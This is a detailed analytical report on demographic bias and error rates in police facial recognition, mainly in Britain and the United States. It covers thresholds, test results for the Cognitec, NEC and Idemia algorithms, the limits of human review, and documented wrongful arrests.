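The error rates quoted for live cameras are averages, so the rate for some people can be much higher. Few people on either side deny that many algorithms confuse members of some groups more often than others, but the two sides disagree about whether the difference matters at the thresholds police use. This is hard to settle in Britain because the authorities won't disclose the threshold for the national database.

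### How one threshold produces different error rates

The same match threshold applies to everyone, but photos of different people get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. One likely reason is the training data, since a network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish its members from one another.

Here is an invented example. When the person searched for isn't in the gallery, the most similar stranger scores 0.60 on average for group A and 0.66 for group B. In both groups, these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

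| Match threshold | Searches that return someone (FPIR), group A | FPIR, group B | Group B's rate divided by group A's | Extra false results for group B per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 21% | 9 | 189 |
| 0.75 | 0.13% | 3.6% | 27 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 0.003% | 0.26% | 81 | 3 |

A stricter threshold increases the ratio between the groups' error rates but reduces the number of extra errors. At the 0.80 setting, the error rate for group B is 81 times that for the other group, but it is still only about one search in 400. A critic could truthfully cite the first figure and a police force the second.

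A group with more pictures in the gallery also gets more false matches, even if the algorithm has the same false match rate for every group.

### NIST's results in 2019 and since

In December 2019, NIST published the best-known study of how error rates differ between demographic groups. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. They were also more common for women than for men. False negatives differed much less between groups.

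Algorithms developed in Asia didn't show such a large gap between Asian and white faces, which supports the explanation that the gap comes from training. In one-to-many searches, Black women had the highest false positive rates. Large gaps between groups were common in 2019, but a few algorithms showed no detectable difference in these searches.

Those algorithms are now seven years old, but CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison, still repeats the old range in *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) to answer whether the technology is biased. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in NIST's newer one-to-one results, from September 2026.

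According to CaraComp, which cites the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best algorithm in March 2025 was 358 times as likely to wrongly match West African women over 65 as Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups seem to come from opposite extremes of the results, and the ratio alone doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's false match rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. In a gallery of 30,000 people from the same group, that would mean about 11 false matches per search for the women and one in about 33 searches for the men.

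A good overall ranking from NIST doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups. How much any difference affects a police search depends on the force's own threshold and gallery.

### The software behind the Police National Database

The most detailed British evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, which the Home Office published in December 2025. The 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of these three ethnic groups.

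The table gives the share of target-absent searches that returned someone (FPIR).

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Black man | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian man | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Asian woman | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Black woman | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |

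The most quoted false positive rates are 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. All four were measured at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.90, there were no false positives for anyone.

Error rates varied with sex and age as well as race. At a setting of 0.80, Black men had a far lower rate than Black women, and the difference was statistically significant. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people over 41.

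The rate for white people apparently comes from the errors of a single volunteer, a woman. The published standard error is as large as the rate, which is what happens when only one person in a group has any errors. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is correct for the 0.80 setting, but it is very unstable, because one more white volunteer with errors might have halved it. At 0.75 the ratio was 12. The rate for Black women is much more precise. Its standard error implies a true rate of roughly 5% to 15% for people and pictures like those in the test.

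A higher threshold reduces these false positives but makes the software miss some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 99% of the Asian men who were in the gallery but only 83% of the Black men. A miss doesn't harm the person in the probe image, but it may leave a victim's case without a suspect.

### Which threshold the police use

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that "at the operational setting used by police", the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. Neither the summary nor the test report says which threshold that setting used.

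In the tests, the software found 97.4% of people at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and more at lower thresholds, so the police were probably using 0.80 or lower, or no threshold at all. If they used 0.75, the relevant rate for Black women was 38.5%, not 9.9%. The Home Office nevertheless described the software as more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

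Both the 99% figure and the differences between groups come from good pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A face from a ceiling camera may be only 30 pixels wide. The laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for pictures of different quality.

Nobody has measured how much poor-quality images widen or narrow the gaps in this software's error rates between groups. When Bhatta and colleagues ran tests with blurred and shrunken American mugshots, error rates differed much more between men and women than between Black and white people.

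### How the make-up of the gallery changes the gap

The testers balanced the test gallery so that they could compare groups fairly, but the real database almost certainly isn't balanced. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used for another calculation, white men made up 69% of arrests in the six groups and Black women 1%. If the 19 million custody pictures follow the same proportions, the database has about 13 million pictures of white men and 190,000 of Black women.

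A search for a white man would then compare him with about 440 times as many white men as in the test, while a search for a Black woman would compare her with only about six times as many Black women. False matches would become more common in both searches, but they would increase much more for the white man. The gap might shrink a lot, or even reverse.

Mansfield's test of NEC's software for the Metropolitan and South Wales police showed how strong this effect can be. He adjusted his results for two imaginary watchlists, each matching the mix of people one of the forces arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, Black women had the highest estimated rate of false positives on the London list of 10,000 faces, about one in 920. On the South Wales list of 1,000 faces, white men had the highest rate, about one in 32,000. These estimates rest on few errors, but they show that the same algorithm and threshold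 can disadvantage different groups in different places.

The Cognitec test includes no such adjustment for the real database. It shows that the software confuses Black women with one another much more readily than it confuses white men with one another, but not how much more often police searches for Black women produce errors.

### The month with a higher threshold

The police knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that the laboratory's review reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

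The council accepts in its documents that the higher threshold reduced differences by race, age and sex, but says it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". When the picture is poor, a strict threshold can keep a real offender out of the results shown to an operator who would have recognised him. The Home Office also points to the human checks on every possible match.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time.

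The two percentages don't settle the argument, because they count every search that returns a "possible match", even if it is the wrong person. A system with no threshold would score 100%. With the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning anyone. To use invented figures, if 35 of those 42 searches had returned only strangers, the change removed 35 false leads and lost at most seven real ones. If only five had returned only strangers, it lost up to 37 real leads. On the laboratory's clear pictures, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the right people, but police pictures are worse and would lose more.

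The police could have checked whether the higher threshold lost correct matches by taking solved cases in which other evidence had established who the offender was, running the original pictures at both thresholds and counting how many correct names disappeared. The reported documents don't mention such a test. Without it, the forces had evidence that the higher threshold gave them fewer names, but not that they caught fewer criminals as a result.

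The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called it "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. At least one wrongful arrest after a face match has since come to light. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes a man named Choudhury, whom officers arrested although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021. One case can't show that the software is biased, but it does show that a false match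 in a retrospective search harms somebody in the gallery, who becomes a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image.

### Two other algorithms on the same faces

The laboratory has tested NEC's and Idemia's algorithms with largely the same volunteers and photographs, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

After the NEC test, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reported "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective searches. This is true only of searches for people who were in the gallery, with no threshold applied. NEC's software ranked the right person first in every such search, so it couldn't do better for one group than for another. But Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 such searches, so it would have done almost as well on this measure. Its main problem appeared only in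 searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

NEC's results for those searches also differed between groups. In Mansfield's retrospective test, 17 volunteers resembled a stranger closely enough to score 0.56 or more. Eleven of them were Black, four were Asian and two were white, although white people accounted for 46% of the searches. He warned that if police chose settings that allowed more false alerts, those alerts would probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. For live cameras, he recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible.

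Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office has bought to replace Cognitec's, did much better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for a right match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between the two gave no errors at all, and so no differences between groups. (The two companies' scores are on different scales.)

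The testers also lowered the threshold to see who would be affected. The fairest way to compare the two algorithms is at settings where their overall false positive rates are similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | FPIR, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
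| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

Idemia's differences are far smaller, though mostly in the same direction. This is good evidence that police can reduce the bias considerably by buying better software.

The perfect result may not carry over to police work. With blurred pictures and a gallery 100 times larger, the two ranges of scores may overlap. No threshold would then avoid all errors, and the differences between groups may return.

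### What "not statistically significant" means

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its errors fall equally on different groups, if the differences aren't statistically significant, or if they have no practical effect on the people involved. The second criterion is the weakest because it is easier to meet with fewer volunteers, and almost any algorithm would meet it with ten.

When the testers set Idemia's threshold to 2,010, the FPIR was 6.6% for Black people, 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for white people. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large 8.8% of the time (a p-value of 0.088). By the usual convention, a difference is significant only if this probability is below 5%, so the difference between the three groups wasn't significant. That doesn't show that the rates are equal, because the published standard errors mean the true gap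 between Black and white people could plausibly be anything from nothing to about six percentage points.

The result also depends on how the testers group people. For Cognitec, they compared white people with Black and Asian people combined. The same comparison for Idemia gives a p-value of roughly 0.03, which would count as significant. But the testers seem to have made such comparisons only when a first test of all the groups was significant, which is a common way to avoid false discoveries. Neither this p-value nor the 0.088 therefore settles whether the software is fair.

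In Mansfield's live test, there were even fewer errors to work with. At the 0.60 threshold, with the settings behind the Home Office's 89% figure, only seven volunteers set off false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were white. Mansfield found no significant imbalance. Yet white people made up 45% of the passes in front of the camera, so if everyone had the same risk, the chance that all seven would come from the other groups is

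0.55⁷ ≈ 1.5%

This calculation somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the pattern was chosen after the results were known. Still, seven people are far too few to rule out a substantial difference. Errors cluster in a few people, so the roughly 4,000 passes are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In the retrospective test, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five strangers. The number of volunteers in each group therefore matters more than the number of searches, and a study would need many more volunteers to show that error rates are nearly equal.

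The Metropolitan Police also called its sample too small when eight of its ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. But chance doesn't explain the imbalance very well. Even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. The algorithm isn't necessarily the cause, since a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. Outsiders would need to know the racial make-up of the watchlists and the crowds to separate the two possible causes.

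People can also face unequal treatment when the matches are right. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its live cameras after academics found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others.

### Children and other gaps in the evidence

None of the three tests included children under 12, and all of them grouped 12-year-olds with young adults, so none gives a separate error rate for children. In Mansfield's live test, the system recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42. But nearly all the police cadets came on the busiest day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having a young face from that of being short in a crowd.

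Mansfield also took all of each volunteer's pictures within a day or two. This weakens the test for teenagers in particular, because a custody photograph taken at 14 may not look much like the same person at 17. The two dozen volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity were too few for separate rates.

### When the replacement will arrive

The Home Office expected to start operational tests of Idemia's algorithm in early 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, said forces could roll out the new algorithm "from next year". The replacement was so far not in general use, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors still found a bias against ethnic minorities in police searches.

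The November announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias", which is more than the test established. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test said only that some settings show no significant variation between groups. It left the choice of settings for later and allowed the police to change them as a matter of operational policy. Forces that want more leads could therefore press for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024.

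## Whether human checks catch false matches

The Home Office can tolerate a biased algorithm, and American police can search without a threshold, because people check the results. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image, then an investigating officer reviews the result and looks for other evidence before arresting anyone. According to the Home Office's summary of the Cognitec test, British police are confident that their training and working practices protect the public from the algorithm's bias.

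New York's rules require a second member of the search team to look at the match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives see it, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026).

Three checks would be a strong safeguard if they were independent, but the operator and the officer look at the same two pictures. If each check independently caught 80% of wrong matches (an invented figure), 200 of 1,000 wrong matches would survive the first check, 40 the second and eight the third. If the officer always agreed with the operator, the second check would catch nothing and 40 wrong matches would survive all three.

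### How well people match strangers' faces

People are good at recognising friends in bad photographs, which may be why they overestimate how well they can compare strangers. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people decided whether pairs of clear, front-facing pictures showed the same person, and were right 89.9% of the time. The two pictures of each person were taken in the same session. The Kent test paired passport-style pictures with student ID photographs taken about nine months apart, and accuracy fell to 66%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

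Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) review those tests in *Peepers & Pixels* and report one of their own that comes closer to police work. They asked 100 untrained students and university staff to judge 320 pairs of mugshots. One picture in each pair was sharp, like a custody photograph, and the researchers shrank the other to leave 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes. They chose difficult pairs, using pictures of different people that an algorithm rated as similar and pictures of the same person that it rated as dissimilar. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes".

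| Pixels between the eyes | Same person, judged correctly | Different people, judged correctly | Average certainty | ArcFace, all pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty here is an average that counts a plain yes or no as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. Accuracy dropped sharply but certainty hardly fell, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the reviewer is right.

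The column for different people is the important one for wrongful arrests. "Unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer, so the 68.2% doesn't mean that everyone else said yes. But the certainty scores for these pairs limit how many people can have been unsure. Participants wrongly accepted a stranger between 11% and 32% of the time at 30 pixels, and between 29% and 57% at 5 pixels.

The participants had no training and little time, so real reviewers may do better. But the pairs were realistically difficult, since a candidate list consists of people who look like the suspect. A reviewer working from a list also has many chances to pick the wrong person, whereas each participant saw only one pair at a time.

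The algorithm, ArcFace, was far more accurate than the people down to 10 pixels. This weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because an untrained reviewer who overrules good software will often be wrong. But ArcFace used a strict threshold in this test. When software returns a ranked list without a threshold, the reviewer has to decide whether any candidate is a match, a decision ArcFace made much better than people did. At 5 pixels ArcFace failed too, accepting 21 of the 32 pairs of strangers as matches.

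### Whether training helps

Training helps people tell true matches from false ones, if they have enough of it. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of NIST and his colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of face images to 57 forensic facial examiners and 31 students, among others. They scored each person on how reliably they rated same-person pairs as more alike than different-person pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. The examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools, so part of the gap may come from time and method.

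In *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidate faces from a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Students made the wrong decision more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, while specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. Experience alone apparently doesn't teach people to judge candidate lists well, perhaps because operators rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

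This makes the phrase "trained operator" less informative than it sounds. A few days of training on the software would produce operators about as accurate as White's passport officers. The police could fairly claim the examiners' accuracy only for operators whose training is comparable to the examiners'.

Even experts are less accurate when the pictures are poor. Merino and colleagues describe a Swedish-led study by Norell and others, in which 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. Their accuracy was 94–99% on the best pictures and 45–54% on the worst. Experts can decline to decide on the worst pictures, and much of the value of training may be in knowing when to do so.

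### Seeing the computer's answer first

A reviewer in a police search also knows that the software has already proposed these faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin measured the effect of such knowledge in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label with an earlier decision, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human.

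The labels shifted people's ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they were attributed to. The volunteers could still tell faces apart as well as before, so they were still comparing them, but they were more willing to call a pair a match when it was labelled a match. This means a police reviewer would accept more correct matches and also more wrong ones.

The same thing can happen to a colleague or supervisor who knows which candidate the first operator chose. It would be better for the second person to review the list without knowing that choice and decide alone. Merino and colleagues point out that combined judgments from several people are significantly more accurate than one person's, but they found no evidence that police combine judgments.

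### Why a lineup after a search is weak evidence

A facial recognition search selects people who look like the offender, so a witness who then identifies one of them in a lineup is partly confirming the resemblance that put that person there.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A witness picks the guilty man from a lineup 60% of the time when he is in it. The witness picks an innocent suspect 5% of the time if detectives found him through, say, a tip about a car, and 30% of the time if the software found him.

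strength of the lineup = chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one

The witness is equally honest and confident in both cases, but their pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 12 after the tip and by only 2 after the search. If the odds were even beforehand, one in 13 of the people picked would be innocent after the tip, and one in three after the search.

Police could fill the other five places in the lineup with people from the same candidate list, so that the suspect no longer stands out. That would protect an innocent suspect somewhat, but it would also make a guilty one harder to pick out. A witness who saw the robber at close range may remember things the picture doesn't show, such as height or a voice, so a lineup can still be useful. But a witness who has only watched the footage is just one more person comparing the same two faces.

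### Robert Williams, Detroit

That is what happened to Robert Williams, the first American whose wrongful arrest after a face match became public. Merino and colleagues reconstruct the search from court documents:

1. A man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and the security video yielded three stills. The image analyst at the Michigan State Police considered the quality poor but searched anyway.
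2. The system ran two algorithms, from Rank One Computing and NEC, and each returned 243 candidates.
3. Williams was ninth on the Rank One list, with an expired driving licence. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but it wasn't on the list. Neither picture was on NEC's list.
4. The analyst chose Williams after finding several features that were "consistent" between the pictures.
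5. Detectives put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft.
6. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

Every check failed in this case. The analyst had good reasons to stop at step 1 and at step 3, where three of the four possible sightings of Williams were missing. The detectives' extra evidence came from looking at the same video again. A call to find out where Williams had been that day might have ruled him out.

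Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that bars police from making an arrest based on a face match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The policy is weak because a lineup counts as additional evidence. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a lineup. The charges were later dropped.

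Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search and a lineup that directly follows it. They also may not hold such a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of the cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

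These are probably the most sensible rules any American police force has, since they target the step that failed. It is hard to tell how well they work, because Detroit also limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions. It ran only nine searches in 2025, and so few would lead to few mistakes even without good checks.

### Arrests in England, Tennessee and Florida

Alvi Choudhury's case in England in 2026 shows the third check failing on its own. Liberty Investigates reports that officers took him into custody for a burglary 100 miles away despite his evidence of work meetings that day. He was later released, but his neighbours had watched officers lead him away in handcuffs, and he couldn't work the next day. The usual defence, that police sort out such mistakes in custody, overlooks these harms. Choudhury has complained about Thames Valley Police. The police now have a second mugshot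 of him, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a false identity to take money from banks when a face search pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. A detective compared the footage with her driving licence and social media pictures and thought she looked like the suspect. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Her lawyer had obtained bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective's review only compared faces again, and nobody looked for the bank records before the arrest.

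Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. A search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office returned Robert Dillon as a "93% match", and two witnesses then picked him from a lineup. Dillon lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The 93% was a similarity score, but a detective could easily have read it as a 93% chance of guilt. The witnesses' identifications were weaker confirmation than they might have been in an ordinary case, because the lineup was built around a man the software had selected for his resemblance to the suspect.

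Asking where the person had been would have prevented the arrest in each of these cases, even without a better algorithm. Merino and colleagues note that in the known American cases police often skipped ordinary steps such as checking alibis. That supports the police view that the tool is fine if officers use it properly, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will.

### Why the number of known cases is a minimum

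In June 2026, CBS News reported over a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit.

Published counts of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition almost certainly miss some cases. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, has seen seven such arrests in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. If the Federation's nine include Robert Williams in Michigan, Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Gatlin in Missouri, at most six can be from New York. In that case, the Federation's list missed at least one of Legal Aid's seven, unless the seventh arrest came after March 2026.

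A false match becomes known only if the person finds out about the search, can prove their innocence and tells somebody. Many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. Somebody who was asleep at home alone has no bank records or work meetings to offer as an alibi, and may accept a plea deal. Counts of known cases also leave out people whom officers questioned but didn't arrest.

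### What auditors found in Britain

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from inspections of police files. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects forces in England and Wales, published its review of retrospective searches in November 2026. The Home Office had requested the review after the Cognitec test.

Bot Mutiny quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

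Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, stressed that the police were committed to using it responsibly. Pete Fussey, the former reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's trials, replied that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement and that some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without further checks. The police chiefs' confidence in their safeguards therefore looks premature. But "some investigators" doesn't show how often this happened, and the inspectors' wording suggests that serious misuse was uncommon in the cases they saw.

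The third check also depends on how well police investigate in general. In September 2026 the same inspectorate reported on 13 forces and rated none of them good at investigating crime. It rated four adequate, seven as requiring improvement and two inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). A force that struggles with the basics of a burglary investigation won't necessarily do better when its lead comes from a facial recognition match.

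Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing any investigation. This is understandable, since some of those cases would otherwise go unsolved. But a case about to close usually has little other evidence, so there is less to contradict a wrong match.

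The data protection regulator, the ICO, also audited police forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of retrospective searches in Leicestershire and live cameras in Essex. In August 2026 the ICO reported on several forces, with mixed findings, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces complied less well in retrospective searches than with live cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists staff training, senior oversight, record keeping and accuracy checks among the weak points. The audits tested whether forces follow data protection law, so they can show that a force keeps poor records of its matches but not how many of those matches were wrong.

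### What reviewers found in the United States

The Washington Post's 2025 investigation *Arrested by AI* examined the third check. Of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Many of those arrested may well have been guilty, and departments that release detailed records may not be typical, but the practice clearly wasn't limited to one or two forces.

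New York City's Department of Investigation published a review of police searches on 17 November 2026. It found that the police largely comply with the city's law on surveillance technology, but also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The police said they were reviewing the findings.

The police department's specialist unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025. The department's Intelligence Division also runs searches. Supervisors did not review about a third of its searches, though the rules require it. CaraComp puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, but it seems to have taken a third of the specialist unit's 26,000 analyses instead of a third of the Intelligence Division's total, which may be far smaller.

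The Legal Aid Society (2025) had already complained to the city's police watchdog about the Intelligence Division. In one case, the specialist unit reported "no match", and hours later a detective uploaded a possible match obtained elsewhere. The society says that a team in the division has been producing matches after the specialists failed to, and that the fire department ran a search for police using Clearview AI and driving-licence photographs, which police rules would have forbidden.

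If Legal Aid is right, the human check worked in the "no match" case, but someone then bypassed it. The later match could still have been correct, but a detective who keeps searching new databases will nearly always get a name eventually, and the file may not show how many searches produced no match.

The New York Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), calls the technology valuable when officers combine it with "human analysis and additional investigation". In April 2025 officers arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness after a facial recognition search. He is six feet two, and he says the man they wanted was five feet six. Additional investigation should have revealed a difference of eight inches. Williams spent two days in custody. His lawyer says that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

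### Are errors rare?

The police have a serious reply, which is that the public knows of very few wrongful arrests despite the large number of searches. British forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, which cites the inspectorate. An officer from South Wales told Computer Weekly that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest there. If the checks were as bad as critics fear, one might expect hundreds of people like Choudhury to have come forward.

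This is some evidence that wrongful arrests aren't common, because arresting the wrong person is a conspicuous mistake and a person with a solid alibi has every reason to complain. But the number of searches is the wrong denominator, because a search can't lead to a wrongful arrest if it returns nobody or the operator rejects every face.

About 74% of the British searches, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. If operators passed on a name in a fifth of those, or about 43,000, and 1% of the names were wrong, police would be given about 430 innocent suspects a year. (The one-fifth and 1% figures are invented.) The published totals don't show what investigators do with people who are wrongly named. They might clear nearly all of them with a phone call, which would mean the safeguard works well and the few known wrongful arrests are exceptions. Or they might arrest a good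 number of them and release them a few hours later, and most of those people might never learn that a face search was involved.

Operators in Scotland may reject many of the faces the software returns. Almost 98% of searches there produce no match or intelligence lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If the software returns faces about as often in Scotland as in the rest of Britain, operators must be rejecting the great majority of them. But the Scottish figure may partly reflect worse custody photographs, and a high rejection rate doesn't show that the matches and leads from the remaining 2% of searches are correct.

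To support the claim that errors are rare, a force would need to know how many names its operators passed on, how many of those people it arrested, and how many it later cleared. Poor records make that difficult. CaraComp reports from the inspection that police don't always log their searches, so a person can become a suspect with no record of why. A force that can't identify wrongful arrests may truthfully say it knows of none, even if some have happened.

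## Accuracy claims that went beyond the evidence

Vendors and police forces have often published accuracy figures that their evidence couldn't support. Most of these figures come from real tests, but the tests used different software, a different setting or an easier task than the claim suggests.

FaceFirst, a California company that supplied face search to police in San Diego, is an early example. Georgetown researchers reported in *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) that it advertised an identification rate above 95%, based on a 2006 test. Software had improved so much by 2016 that the product may well have been better than advertised. Buyers couldn't tell, though, and even a current figure would have been little help without a threshold and a false positive rate. But in its contract with San Diego's regional government, the company made no promises about accuracy.

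### Politicians as test subjects

Critics' figures also depend on how they set up the test. In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, a face search service that Amazon was selling to police. It built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

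The 28 errors give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5.2%. The error rate per comparison was about two in a million. Eleven of the 28 members wrongly matched (39%) were people of colour, who made up only about 20% of Congress.

Amazon replied that a threshold of 80% was far too low for police work and that it recommended 99%. It repeated the search at 99% with a gallery of more than 850,000 faces from a dataset commonly used in academic research, and reported no false matches.

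Both results can be true, because the tests used different thresholds. The ACLU found errors at the default setting, while Amazon found none in 535 searches at a stricter 99%, even with a gallery 34 times as large. But with that many searches, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 180. Amazon also didn't report how many people the software would miss at 99%, which is the drawback of a stricter threshold.

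Amazon's defence also depended on police following its advice. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police user of Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold.

Clearview AI borrowed the idea of testing with politicians in October 2019. A three-person panel, including a former chief judge of New York, searched Clearview's database for 834 members of Congress and of the Texas and California legislatures. The app found all of them, and Clearview advertised it as 100% accurate.

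Clearview's panel said it had followed the ACLU's method, but the two tests measured opposite errors. The ACLU searched for people who were presumably not in the gallery, so any match was wrong, while Clearview searched for people whose clear photographs are widely available online, so a correct match was always available. Clearview's result is good evidence that the app can find politicians, but it doesn't show how the app would perform on a blurred picture of someone with no photographs online. The ACLU objected strongly to the comparison.

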